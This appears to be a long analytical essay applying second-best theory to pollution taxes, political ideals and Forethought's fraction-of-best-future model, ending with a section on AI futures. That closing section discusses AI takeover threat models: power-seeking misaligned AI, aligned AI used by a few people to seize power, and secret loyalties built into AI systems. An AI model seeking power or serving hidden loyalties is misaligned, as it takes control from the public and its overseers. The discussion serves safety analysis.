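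### A pollution tax in an economy that taxes wages

Some economists doubt that the theory has any practical use. Richard Wagner, in *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, describes it as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The phrase recalls J. H. Clapham's complaint in 1922 that economists sorted industries into types without being able to say which real industries belonged in each. Wagner thinks the theory suits blackboard demonstrations, but that public issues call for plausible reasoning. Lipsey would agree about whole economies. For particular distortions, however, economists have filled some of the boxes with estimates, as they have for cement and for pollution taxes in economies that already tax work.

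Suppose each unit of a polluting good does £30 of damage, so the ideal tax is £30 a unit. To see how a tax on wages changes the ideal tax, one first needs to know how much it costs people when the government raises another pound.

If workers earn £1,000 in total and pay 40% of it in tax, raising the rate by one percentage point takes another £10 from them. They now keep 59p of each extra pound they earn instead of 60p. If they respond by working 0.5% less, their earnings fall by £5, and the government loses £2 of the tax it used to collect. The workers are £10 worse off but the government gains only £8, so each pound raised costs them £1.25.

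Now suppose a pollution tax of £t persuades someone to buy one unit less. The buyer loses almost nothing, because that unit was worth only what it cost. The neighbours gain £30. The government loses £t of revenue and has to recover it by taxing wages, which costs people £1.25 for every pound. The tax is at its best level when the gain equals the loss:

1.25t = 30, so t = 24.

If the government could recover the money through a payment that did not affect how much people work, recovering each pound would cost £1 and the best tax would be the full £30. The £24 figure also assumes that the polluting good is no more likely than other goods to be used in people's free time. If people mostly used it when not working, such as petrol for weekend trips, a higher tax would help by making free time less attractive.

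Agnar Sandmo derived the general rule, damage divided by the cost of raising a pound, in 1975. In 1996 Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder combined a theoretical model with a simulation of the US economy and found that the best pollution tax was generally below the damage, and fell further as existing taxes became more distorting. Many economists had expected existing taxes to strengthen the case for pollution taxes, since a government could use the revenue to cut taxes on work. Such cuts do encourage work, but a pollution tax also raises prices, so an hour's wage buys less.

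Barrage (2020), in *Optimal Dynamic Carbon Taxes in a Climate–Economy Model with Distortionary Fiscal Policy*, studied the same question with a model that links the world economy and the climate over time. Governments in the model fund their spending with taxes that discourage work and saving. The best carbon taxes were 8% to 24% lower than when governments could raise money without discouraging either.

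This correction is much smaller than the one for cement, where the best tax was only a fraction of the damage. In the worked example, if pollution falls in proportion to the tax, following the first-best rule and charging the full £30 achieves 94% of the gain from charging £24. A government with no estimate of its own would therefore lose little by taxing at full damage if wage taxes were the only complication, but it could lose a great deal if the polluters were also a few powerful firms. These models depend on assumptions about how people and firms respond, but a regulator can use them to judge roughly how large the adjustment should be, which the theorem alone does not show.

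### Approximation as a default

Political philosophers rarely have estimates of this kind. Oba (2024), in *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?*, argues that reformers should still try to approximate an ideal unless they have good evidence against doing so. Oba separates four warnings that critics might be giving:

- Very strong: approximating an ideal never leads to the best available result.
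- Strong: it is likely to fail.
- Moderate: it occasionally fails, in ways that are hard to avoid.
- Weak: it does not necessarily succeed.

Oba argues that critics have established only the weak warning, though they often write as if they had established the moderate one. The mere possibility of failure is no more a reason to change policy than the possibility of an alien invasion is. To support the moderate warning, critics would need examples showing that failures are fairly common and hard to avoid. Oba thinks Sen's wine example and Goodin's car example show neither, because no one who knows what matters in a wine or a car would make those mistakes.

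The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives a more political example. Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality holds people responsible for their choices, but only if the background distribution of resources is fair. Wolff warns that governments might adopt only the part about responsibility, which is easier, and end up with something like Thatcherism. Oba replies that a government that understood the theory would know that the theory rests on equal concern for every person. It would therefore treat responsibility and fair background conditions as one unit, like a doctor who never prescribes pill B without pill A.

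Treating connected parts as a unit is good advice, but it requires knowing which parts are connected, and the theorem is most worrying when nobody knows. Economics also has better examples of the problem than the wine example. Customs unions can harm their members, and charging cement firms for the full damage from their carbon emissions can lower welfare at moderate estimates of that damage. Governments cannot easily remove the foreign tariffs or market power that cause these harms. These cases support the moderate warning for economic policy, but nobody has counted how often such failures happen, in economics or elsewhere.

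Oba calls the positive proposal "sophisticated approximation". Reformers choose carefully which features to compare, as in Hammerton and Patra's notion of relevant descriptive similarity, then move towards the ideal in steps and revise their approach as they learn. They can temporarily move away from the ideal when a step towards it looks dangerous. Oba expects a society closer to the ideal to be better now, to have a better chance of reaching the ideal later, and to give people more knowledge of what the ideal is like.

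The evidence for the first of these is thin. Oba imagines Americans whose ideal is Germany's economic system, in which workers help run companies, and assumes, for illustration, a correlation of 0.7 between how close an arrangement is to that ideal and how desirable it is. Oba also notes that similar institutions tend to reinforce one another, so each step should make the next more valuable. This is also a reason to worry about the early steps. If worker representatives on company boards depend on strong unions and patient banks, a country that adopts only the representatives may gain little or even end up worse off.

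It is also not enough for the correlation to be better than chance, as Oba suggests it is. Across the four cement arrangements, the number of ideal conditions met has a correlation of about 0.1 with welfare. It is positive only because the complete ideal ranks first, which doesn't help a regulator who can complete only one step. A correlation over all possible arrangements doesn't show how a small change from a particular one will affect welfare.

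Oba is probably right that being close to an ideal often makes it easier to reach. A country with a negative income tax, which pays money to people on low earnings, already has much of the administration that a universal basic income would need. It could be nearer to that ideal than a country with German-style social insurance, even if social insurance is the better system in the meantime. But existing institutions also give some people an interest in keeping them. Health insurance through employers covers more people than no insurance, but insurers and well-covered employees may then resist a public scheme.

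The claim about knowledge seems the safest, because a country learns more about worker representation by trying it than by reading about it. But it can often learn the same thing from a pilot scheme in one region, without moving the whole society closer to the ideal.

Oba's default resembles Ng's third-best rule, since both follow the ideal when there is too little evidence to do anything more precise. It faces an objection similar to the one Lipsey raised against Ng, because someone who cannot tell whether a step will help or harm could just as well leave things as they are. Oba needs evidence that the particular reform can be expected to improve things.

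### Three other ways to choose

Sen and Wiens think reformers should compare the available options without giving the ideal a special role. Wiens suggests starting from a society's failures, finding out what causes them and looking for a way to remove them. In the draft book *The Best and the Rest* (2024), Wiens goes further, arguing that models of ideal societies can clarify ideas but give no reason to accept one claim about what people should do over another. For example, Rousseau's imagined assembly, in which citizens vote on laws for the common good, helps readers see what he meant by remaining free while obeying the law, but it doesn't show that a modern country should hold such assemblies.

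Oba objects that case-by-case comparison takes a lot of work, because reformers have to assess every option afresh, and that it is inconsistent, because a government might introduce a basic income one year and abolish it the next. Neither objection is decisive, because reformers who start from a known injustice have fewer options to assess, and a sensible comparison would take into account the drawbacks of reversing a policy. Oba accepts that when a society has slavery or another grave injustice, an immediate improvement may matter far more than progress towards an ideal.

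A better objection is that step-by-step comparison can be short-sighted. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, uses the example of scattering iron in the sea to grow plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. Anyone comparing two otherwise identical societies would prefer the one with no iron in its oceans, but someone planning how to limit climate change might decide to add the iron if the science supported it. Step-by-step comparison can avoid this mistake only if it considers the later effects of each option as well as the immediate ones.

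Goodin's robustness strategy is to choose a policy that will still be a good choice if new options become available. Suppose policy C is worth 70 a year and policy D is worth 65. Policy B, worth 90 a year, may become possible in five years, but the government could switch to it only from D. Over ten years, C yields 700, while D yields an expected 650 plus 125 times the probability that B becomes available. D is therefore the better choice if that probability is above 40%.

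This calculation depends only on the value of each policy, the chance that B will become possible and the ability to switch, not on whether C or D resembles the ideal. Oba nevertheless describes the robustness strategy as approximation over a longer period. That description is sound to the extent that resemblance might help someone guess which policy will be easier to convert.

Estlund proposes a method he calls countervailing deviation, in which reformers deliberately move further from the ideal. When part of the ideal is missing, they ask what value has been lost and whether some other change could restore it. In Estlund's example, an ideal society has no limits on political spending, and its citizens have comparable means to make themselves heard. In a real society, the rich can drown out everyone else. Limiting campaign spending adds a second departure from the ideal, by restricting speech,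 but may restore some of the ideal's equal political influence.

Oba thinks such cases are rare and that campaign limits are better understood as serving a different ideal, balanced debate. But economic examples suggest that such cases are fairly common. In the ideal city, bus fares cover the cost of a ride and drivers pay for the delays they cause. When the city cannot charge drivers, cheap fares take it further from the ideal but reduce the harm from the missing charge. Countervailing deviation requires knowing which value was lost and how the new measure restores it. A spending limit might also protect well-known politicians, which could worsen the inequality it was meant to correct.

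### Routes that go downhill

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus pictured possible societies as a landscape in which similar societies lie close together and height represents justice. If each feature of a society added the same amount of justice regardless of the others, the landscape would have a single peak, and anyone who kept climbing would reach it. When features affect one another, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks.

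For example, a city might have to decide whether to widen its roads, whether to run frequent buses and whether to charge drivers to enter the centre. The values are invented, on the assumption that a charge is a burden without buses and that buses run half empty without a charge.

| Arrangement | Value | Differences from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Buses and charge (ideal) | 100 | 0 |
| Buses, charge and wide roads | 85 | 1 |
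| Wide roads | 60 | 3 |
| Wide roads and buses | 55 | 2 |
| No change | 50 | 2 |
| Wide roads and charge | 50 | 2 |
| Buses | 45 | 1 |
| Charge | 40 | 1 |

A council that makes one change at a time, and only if it helps immediately, will widen the roads and then stop, because adding only buses or only a charge would make things worse. It ends up at 60, with an arrangement as far from the ideal as possible. To reach 100, it would first have to accept a fall to 45 if it starts with buses, or to 40 if it starts with the charge.

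Whether to accept that loss depends on how long it lasts and what happens if the second reform fails. Suppose the council is planning over 12 years. Widening the roads would bring 10 a year more than making no change, or 120 in all. If the council runs buses first, the city loses 5 a year until voters decide on the charge after two years. If they approve it, the city gains 50 a year for the remaining ten years and ends up 490 ahead of making no change. If they reject it and the city has to keep the buses, it ends up 60 behind. Buses are the better choice only if the chance of approval is above about 33%.

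Suppose the city leases its buses. After a rejection it can return them and widen the roads, ending up 90 ahead instead of 60 behind. The required chance of approval falls to 7.5%, so being able to reverse a reform can matter more than the size of the first loss.

Gaus stressed that people know much more about societies close to their own than about distant ones. If the ideal city turned out to be worth 70 instead of 100, the council would need a 30% chance of approval with leased buses and a 72% chance with permanent ones. Gaus thought reformers must often choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal, and he was wary of giving up the nearby improvement. Berg replies that a society with no long-term goal may get stuck on a low peak. Berg accepts that people will never agree on a complete ideal, but proposes that they agree on some of its concrete features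 while still disagreeing about the theory behind them. The council's supporters could agree on buses and a charge without agreeing whether the purpose was cleaner air or fairness to people without cars.

These calculations also treat the gains and losses as if the same people received both. Some of the passengers and taxpayers who bear the losses of the first two years will have moved away before the benefits arrive. A council should therefore consider compensating them, as well as checking whether the total gains exceed the total losses.

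## Reading a future as a fraction of the best achievable one

The council could compare its arrangements because each had a value, from 40 for the charge alone to 100 for the ideal. Nobody has such figures for the long-term future, which could be anything from human extinction to a civilisation spread across many galaxies. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought wanted to compare what the world would lose if humanity died out with what it would lose if humanity survived but made poor use of its chances. They used gambles to build a scale for this comparison.

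### A scale made of gambles

On this scale, 0 is near-term extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, and 1 is the best achievable future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which gives the series' definitions, places the best achievable future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so the chance of a future at least that good is 1 in 10,000.

Every other future is scored by comparing it with a gamble between the best achievable future and extinction. One of the essay's examples is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time are happy and free, live in peace, and cause hardly any suffering to animals or machines. The comparison is between having this utopia for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best achievable future and extinction otherwise. The gamble is better when p is nearly 1 and worse when p is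 nearly 0, so at some p in between the two options are equally good. That p is the utopia's fraction. Someone who finds them equally good at p = 0.8 thinks common-sense utopia achieves 80% of what the future could be worth.

The method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s when such comparisons yield consistent numbers. To yield them, a moral view must compare any two prospects and rank them without cycles. It must not treat any outcome as so good or bad that the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. If it ranks one prospect above another, it must keep that order when both gain the same chance of some third outcome. Some reasonable views fail these tests and so assign no fractions, such as those on which some futures cannot be compared.

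A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine these fractions. The cube root of the clinic's product xyz, like its logarithm, ranks every budget in the same order as the product itself. But under the milder of the landlord's two contracts, the second best has 88.9% of the ideal's value on the product and 96.1% on the cube root. Under the harsher contract, it has 33.1% on the product and 69.2% on the cube root. Which scale is right depends on the gambles the manager would accept. A manager who finds the milder contract exactly as good as an 88.9% chance of the ideal, with a worthless clinic otherwise, should use the product. A more cautious manager, who would want a 96.1% chance, should use the cube root. The fraction therefore reflects an attitude to risk. The cement region's 96% is a fraction in this sense only for someone who thinks an even chance of the full 1,250 or nothing is exactly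 as good as a certain 625.

A fraction measures how good a future is, but it doesn't determine what anyone may do to bring that future about. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a person could think a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than a certain, pleasant, mediocre future, and still think it wrong to take that gamble on other people's behalf.

### Surviving and flourishing

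The series splits the future's expected value into two parts. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* (F) is the average fraction across the futures in which it does. Since the other futures are worth about 0,

expected value ≈ S × F.

The line between the two parts is a matter of definition. In the supplement to the series, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell count any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive, even if people are still alive in it.

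The series illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%.

| Situation | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | – |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Slightly better futures | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |
| The best achievable future whenever humanity survives | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

Poor futures therefore account for 36 times as much lost value as the risk of catastrophe. In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), and it rises quickly as survival becomes more likely and good futures rarer. It is 361 when S is 95% and F is 5%, and 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%.

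These ratios compare the sizes of two problems but don't measure how much anyone can do about either. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing gets 10 to 100 times less attention, which should make extra work on it more useful, but that it is also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They think these roughly cancel out.

Multiplying S by F also hides a connection between them. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the rescued future is worth 1.9% on average. The supplement compares this with the plain average of 10% and concludes that the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. The gap is a little wider, because the supplement defines Flourishing as an average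 over the futures that survive. Most of those are well run, which raises the average to 12%.

### Easygoing and fussy views

How low Flourishing is depends largely on the moral view used to assign the fractions. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best on that view, and *fussy* if only a few do. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is at least 50% as good as the best achievable one. Specifically, a view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of futures, weighted by probability, are mostly great, assuming humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes.

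The simplest fussy view is linear, meaning that twice the resources, equally well used, are worth twice as much. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best achievable value. The best uses of a galaxy may also be worth far more than almost any others. To come close to the best achievable future, humanity would therefore need most of the available resources and would have to use them in almost exactly the right way.

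If value has an upper limit, common-sense utopia can be mostly great, but this depends heavily on how the view counts bad things, such as lives of suffering. Suppose g stars' worth of good lives is worth g/(1 + g), which is already 1/2 for one star and approaches 1 as g grows. A view could apply this formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, or it could subtract first and apply the formula to what is left. The table shows the results for the 10²² or so stars in reach.

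| Future | Linear view | Limited, good and bad counted separately | Limited, good and bad netted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star, nothing else | almost 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Every star good except one, which is equally bad | almost 100% | just under 50% | almost 100% |
| Equal numbers of good and bad stars, plus one good star | almost 0% | almost 0% | 50% |

Counting separately is easygoing about scale but extremely fussy about harm, since a single bad star among 10²² removes half the value. Netting first is the only easygoing option in the table, but its last result is strange, because one star moves the future from worthless to mostly great while half the universe is in misery. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a view that limits good but not harm will tend to favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one. Limiting the value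 of the whole universe doesn't help, because the universe probably contains so many other civilisations that humanity's contribution falls on an almost straight stretch of the curve.

They conclude by elimination that easygoing views are probably wrong. The argument is therefore only as strong as its list of alternatives, and it has to overcome an intuition that they admit is strong. Most people would surely prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a gamble with a tiny chance of something better and extinction otherwise, but a linear view prefers the gamble even if the chance of a near-best future is only 0.001%. Moorhouse has since described some views on which a great future is still easy to reach. For example, someone might be satisfied if their own "neck of the woods" goes as they wish and the rest of the universe avoids anything morally repugnant. Moorhouse thinks such positions are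 weaker than they look but "not totally doomed".

A narrow target can also be a likely one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers which aims might similarly lead to a future close to the best achievable one. It finds that the most likely route is for some people to come to hold sufficiently accurate moral views and then trade with everyone else, though this works only under the right conditions.

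### Value as a product of factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating a future's value as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, to explain how a future that sounds excellent could achieve so little. The factors might be how happy people are, how free they are, how varied their lives are, and how much of the available resources they use. Similarly, someone with good health, friends and money who suffers from severe depression may have a life closer to average than to the best possible.

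| Factor scores | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ten factors at 0.9 | 0.90 | 35% |
| Ten factors at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| Nine factors at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 | 0.78 | 2% |

If five such factors are independent and each is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 3% of the theoretical maximum. The best achievable future, at the 99.99th percentile, scores only about 0.64, because even a very lucky civilisation does not score 1 on every factor. About 0.6% of futures reach half of that score, so the model is fussy by the 1% test.

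Much of the pessimism comes from treating the factors as independent. If some common cause, such as the quality of institutions, always gave all five the same score, the average future would be worth 17% of the maximum instead of 3%, even though each factor's average score would still be 0.5.

In this model, a future can fall far short of the best achievable one, but improving one condition never makes it worse. A future's value is the product of its factors, so raising one factor by a tenth raises the total by a tenth, whatever the other factors are, as long as they are above zero. Estlund's Superset principle, on which each part of an ideal is worth adding even when others are missing, is therefore true here. But counting the conditions a future meets in full can give a misleading picture of its value. The third future in the table meets nine of ten conditions in full and is worth 10%,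 while the first meets none in full and is worth 35%.

The model can also help in deciding which factor to improve first. If nine factors stand at 0.9 and one at 0.3, the future is worth 11.6% of the best achievable one. Raising the weak factor by 0.1 increases this to 15.5%, while raising a strong one by 0.1 increases it only to 12.9%. So if each improvement takes the same effort, it is best to start with the weakest factor.

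However, a low fraction does not mean that a single repair will achieve much. If ten factors multiply together and each is at 0.5, completely fixing one raises the future from 0.1% to 0.2% of the best achievable value. If each is at 0.9, fixing one adds 3.9 percentage points, about forty times as much. When many things are going wrong independently, the gap is very large, but any one reform closes almost none of it. A large gap is therefore weaker evidence of a large opportunity, unless a reform can raise many factors together.

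### How reversals come back

The absence of reversals depends on assuming that raising one factor leaves the others unchanged and that no factor is negative. Either or both assumptions could be false in a real future.

The first can fail for resources. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources and each person's welfare is the square root of their share, minus 1, so a life on less than 1 unit is bad for the person living it. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare.

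| People (billions) | Resources each | Welfare each | Total welfare | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 16 | 64% |
| 25 (ideal) | 4 | 1 | 25 | 100% |
| 64 | 1.56 | 0.25 | 16 | 64% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 144 | 0.69 | −0.17 | −24 | −96% |

Total welfare is still the number of people times the welfare of each, but now a larger population means fewer resources for each person. Suppose the civilisation permanently loses half its resources, perhaps because a rival has claimed them. If it kept the ideal population of 25 billion, each person would get 2 units and total welfare would be 10.4. With 12.5 billion people on 4 units each, total welfare would be 12.5. Moving from the smaller population to the ideal one would therefore meet the ideal's population condition but lower total welfare. The ideal share of 4 units each is still right, but only someone who knows the welfare formula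 can tell that this is the condition to keep, rather than the population.

A factor that turns negative can do more damage. Suppose a government hoards most of the resources and gives each person only 0.64 units, for a welfare of −0.2. Ten billion people then have a total welfare of −2, and raising the population to the ideal 25 billion lowers the total to −5. With 4 units each, the same increase would have raised it from 10 to 25. The ideal has many people because their lives are good, much as the ideal prescription includes pill B because the patient is also taking pill A.

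The Surviving × Flourishing model has the same weak point. If F were negative, every increase in S would make the expected future worse, and MacAskill and Trammell state that they assume F is positive. They also note that, on some moral views, preventing a catastrophe could be bad even when the future is good on average. For example, if Flourishing in their well-run world were 22% instead of 19%, and in their badly run world −2% instead of 1%, the plain average would still be 10%, but a future rescued from catastrophe would be worth −0.8% on average.

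On some of the limited views, expanding to more stars can bring a civilisation closer to the ideal in one respect but lower the value it achieves. If good and bad count separately, a civilisation of 99 good stars achieves 99% of the best achievable value. The ideal uses every star, but expanding to all 10²² and letting one go bad reduces the fraction to just under 50%. On the linear view, the same expansion would be an immense improvement.

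In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to the series (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). One participant objected that the essays assume the future will be good by default. Moorhouse (2026), in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, replied that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that such futures are neither negligible nor very unlikely. That is a fair reason for a simpler model, but leaving out negative futures removes one of the main ways in which partial progress could do harm. The model's lack of reversals is therefore no evidence that they are rare.

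### Where a fraction comes from

The theorem of the second best shows that meeting more of an ideal's conditions doesn't always make an outcome better. This isn't an objection to comparing futures directly by their value, and a fraction defined by gambles compares them that way. If one future achieves 70% of the best achievable value and another 60%, the first is better on the view that produced the numbers, however few of the ideal's features it shares.

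In practice, though, nobody can make this comparison. MacAskill advises acting as if we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, so anyone who states a fraction is judging a gamble without being able to describe its best outcome. They have to estimate the fraction indirectly, for example by multiplying factors together, arguing about how resources are likely to be used, or listing things a good future should have.

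The theorem applies when an analyst estimates a future's value by counting how many features of the ideal it has. Suppose an analyst names ten features of an excellent future, expects humanity to secure eight, and reports 80%. That figure is right if each feature adds a tenth of the value regardless of the others. If the features multiply and the two failures score 0.1 each, the future is worth 1%. If failures can offset one another, as monopoly and unpriced pollution do, a future with fewer of the features may be worth more. Calling the 80% a fraction of the best achievable future is therefore misleading, because it measures how closely the future resembles the ideal rather than how valuable it is.

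Even a correct fraction does not show which change would help. In the population table, civilisations of 4 billion and 64 billion people both reach 64% of the best achievable value, but the first should grow and the second should shrink.

The thresholds in the series can also mislead. As Forethought notes, nothing special happens at 50%, and going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. A policy with a 10% chance of a future worth 60%, and otherwise one worth 5%, has an expected value of 10.5%. A policy that guarantees 30% is almost three times as good, but it has no chance of a mostly-great future. Maximizing the chance of a mostly-great future would therefore mean choosing the worse policy.

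A participant in the 2026 thread raised the practical version of this point and mentioned Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Since the series itself predicts that humanity will miss the best futures, the participant asked, why not concentrate on better conditions that are within reach? Moorhouse answered that making great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for raising expected value, not a replacement for it. Moorhouse hoped that aiming for great futures and improving ordinary ones would recommend similar steps, such as preventing concentrations of power, which seems good on both approaches. The two aims may agree about concentrated power, but it isn't safe to assume that they generally do, since the council that wanted buses and a charge could not pursue them by taking whichever step helped immediately.

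### Moving the ceiling

When the rival claims half the resources, the best future the civilisation can still reach has a total welfare of 12.5. Keeping 25 billion people would give 10.4, which is 41% of the original best and 83% of the new one. The 41% reflects everything the civilisation has lost, including what it can no longer recover, while the 83% measures how well it is doing with what remains.

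Changing the ceiling halfway through a comparison is a mistake. Suppose the civilisation first has 64 billion people and all 100 units, so it achieves 64% of the ceiling. It then loses half its resources and responds perfectly with 12.5 billion people. Measured against the new best, its fraction rises to 100%, while total welfare falls from 16 to 12.5. MacAskill and Trammell warn about this in a note and keep the original ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse fix the best achievable future for a similar reason. Otherwise, a reform that made every future better would also raise the standard, "like a receding oasis".

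A fixed ceiling is the right choice for scoring outcomes, but the old ideal's conditions can mislead decisions once one of them can never be met. The civilisation should plan for 12.5 billion people, and it can still report the result as 50% of what it might have had.

As long as every option has the same ceiling, dividing each option's value by it changes no decision. With the resources intact, 25 billion people are better than 64 billion whether the totals are written as 25 and 16 or as 100% and 64%. Similarly, according to the supplement, multiplying every option's value by a constant doesn't change the options' relative expected value. Someone comparing two policies on a single moral view could therefore leave the ceiling out.

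The value of the best achievable future affects how large the problems look. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing is 10%, as in the series, with surviving futures worth 10 units on average and the best worth 100. One policy raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, an expected gain of 0.1 units. Another raises the average value of surviving futures from 10 to 10.5, an expected gain of 0.4. If the best achievable future is instead worth 200 and nothing else changes, flourishing falls to 5%, and the expected loss from poor futures rises from 36 to 76 times the expected loss from catastrophe. The second policy still gains four times as much as the first.

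A ratio such as 36 therefore shows how much room there is for improvement, which is a good reason to look for ways to improve the future but weak evidence that any exist. The ratio also depends on which future counts as the best achievable one. In the model with five random factors, the essay uses the future at the 99.9th percentile, with a score of 0.48, although its definition specifies the 99.99th. The average future is worth 6.5% of the future at the 99.9th percentile and 4.9% of the one at the 99.99th. The difference is small here, but the choice of percentile would matter much more on a view where most of the value lies in a few extraordinarily good outcomes.

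A ceiling also helps communication, provided everyone knows what it is. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked what 100% meant in the phrase "expected value of 1%" and was told that it meant the value of a best feasible future.

Dividing a future's value by that of the best achievable future is harmless under a single moral view, but it can change which option ranks higher when someone is unsure which view is right, because each view has its own maximum. Suppose common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the maximum on a limited view and 0.01% on a linear view, and the two views are equally likely to be correct. The alternative is a gamble with a 30% chance of the best achievable future and extinction otherwise. If each view's best future counts as 1, the utopia averages 0.40 and the gamble 0.30, so the utopia ranks higher. If the linear view's best future counts as ten times the limited view's,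 the gamble ranks higher, averaging 1.65 to the utopia's 0.40.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it implausible to give every moral view the same ceiling on value. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the equal-ceiling rule, that discovery would have cut the weight of a linear view in everyday decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been, which they find absurd. On the methods they prefer, the linear view's best future counts for more than the limited view's. They call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusion, but anyone who averages fractions across moral views has chosen a method of comparison, even if unintentionally.

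The zero point can shift too. If humanity died out, aliens might eventually use some of the resources humans would have used. Under the supplement's formula, a Flourishing of 10% becomes 7.7% if aliens would on average use half of those resources. Unlike a change of ceiling, a shift in the zero point affects decisions, because it lowers the value of preventing extinction.

### A small fraction can be a good future

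A future that achieves a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than the present world. The joy and freedom in it would be real and could exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. But a low percentage sounds like failure, and it may make such a future seem barren or hollow. In the 2026 thread, Moorhouse called this a "missing mood" in the way the series presents its numbers.

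The discovery of the universe's size is another example. On a linear view, it cut common-sense utopia's fraction of the best achievable future by a factor of more than a billion, but it made life no worse for the hundred billion people who would live there.

The mood matters because someone who hears "0.01%" may conclude that there is little to lose. On a linear view, that person would prefer a very small chance of a near-best future to the certainty of common-sense utopia. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to achieve a cosmos filled with blissful AIs. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish between valuing a gamble and being entitled to take it, but this answers the worry only for people who accept limits on what they may do in pursuit of a better outcome. For anyone else, the case for the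 gamble depends on whether the linear view is right, and a fraction computed from that view cannot show that it is.

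## Judging AI futures that meet only some of the ideal's conditions

Writers on advanced AI often argue about what happens if the world meets one condition of a good future, such as AI that does what people ask, but misses another. As in the cement region, checking such an argument means comparing four cases: neither condition met, each met alone, and both met. The comparison may reveal a reversal or a shortfall, or it may be inconclusive because it depends on quantities nobody knows.

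### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

An AI system is *aligned*, in a narrow sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Safety researchers work on alignment because a very capable system with other goals might take power from humanity. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so such a system would have some reason to seek them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take this danger seriously but argue that alignment creates another. An AI that pursues its operators' goals will pursue bad ones too, and an AI able to overpower humanity could do so on behalf of a few people.

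Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could get exclusive access to the systems best suited to seizing power. In a summary of the report, they point out that even dictators now depend on other people to fight, govern and work for them. AI that can do those jobs would remove this check on their power.

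Alignment could then make things worse, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a few people control the most capable AI, and a disobedient system has a 30% chance of taking over. Training it to obey cuts that chance to 5% but gives its controllers a 35% chance of taking over. If power is widely shared, so that institutions can stop anyone who tries to take over, the controllers' chance is only 5%. A future is worth 100 without a takeover and 0 with one.

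| AI obeys its operators | Power widely shared | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of human takeover using AI | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30% | 0% | 70 |
| Yes | No | 5% | 35% | 60 |
| No | Yes | 30% | 0% | 70 |
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 5% | 90 |

The zeros follow Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reasoning that people who cannot direct an AI cannot use it for a complicated seizure of power. Obedience lowers value by 10 when power is concentrated and raises it by 20 when power is shared. With concentrated power, obedience does harm only if the controllers' chance of taking over is above 25%. The result also depends on how bad each takeover would be. If a future under human rulers were worth 50 instead of 0, obedience with concentrated power would be worth 77.5, and the reversal would disappear.

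In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one. Developers can monitor an AI closely in training and try to reward only good behaviour, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans. But the comparison should be between the AIs and humans that would actually seize power. An AI takeover would suggest that training had failed, and AI values might vary more widely than human ones. Davidson thinks a takeover would mainly show that the AI had not learned to defer to people, which is weaker evidence that its other values were bad. People who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless, and some may be sadistic or vengeful.

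Davidson also gives reasons for the opposite view, including that a ruler with no rivals left has less reason to mistreat anyone and that future training may reward finishing tasks much more than kindness. A participant on the forum LessWrong recalled in reply that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, though both rankings are judgements about events that have never happened.

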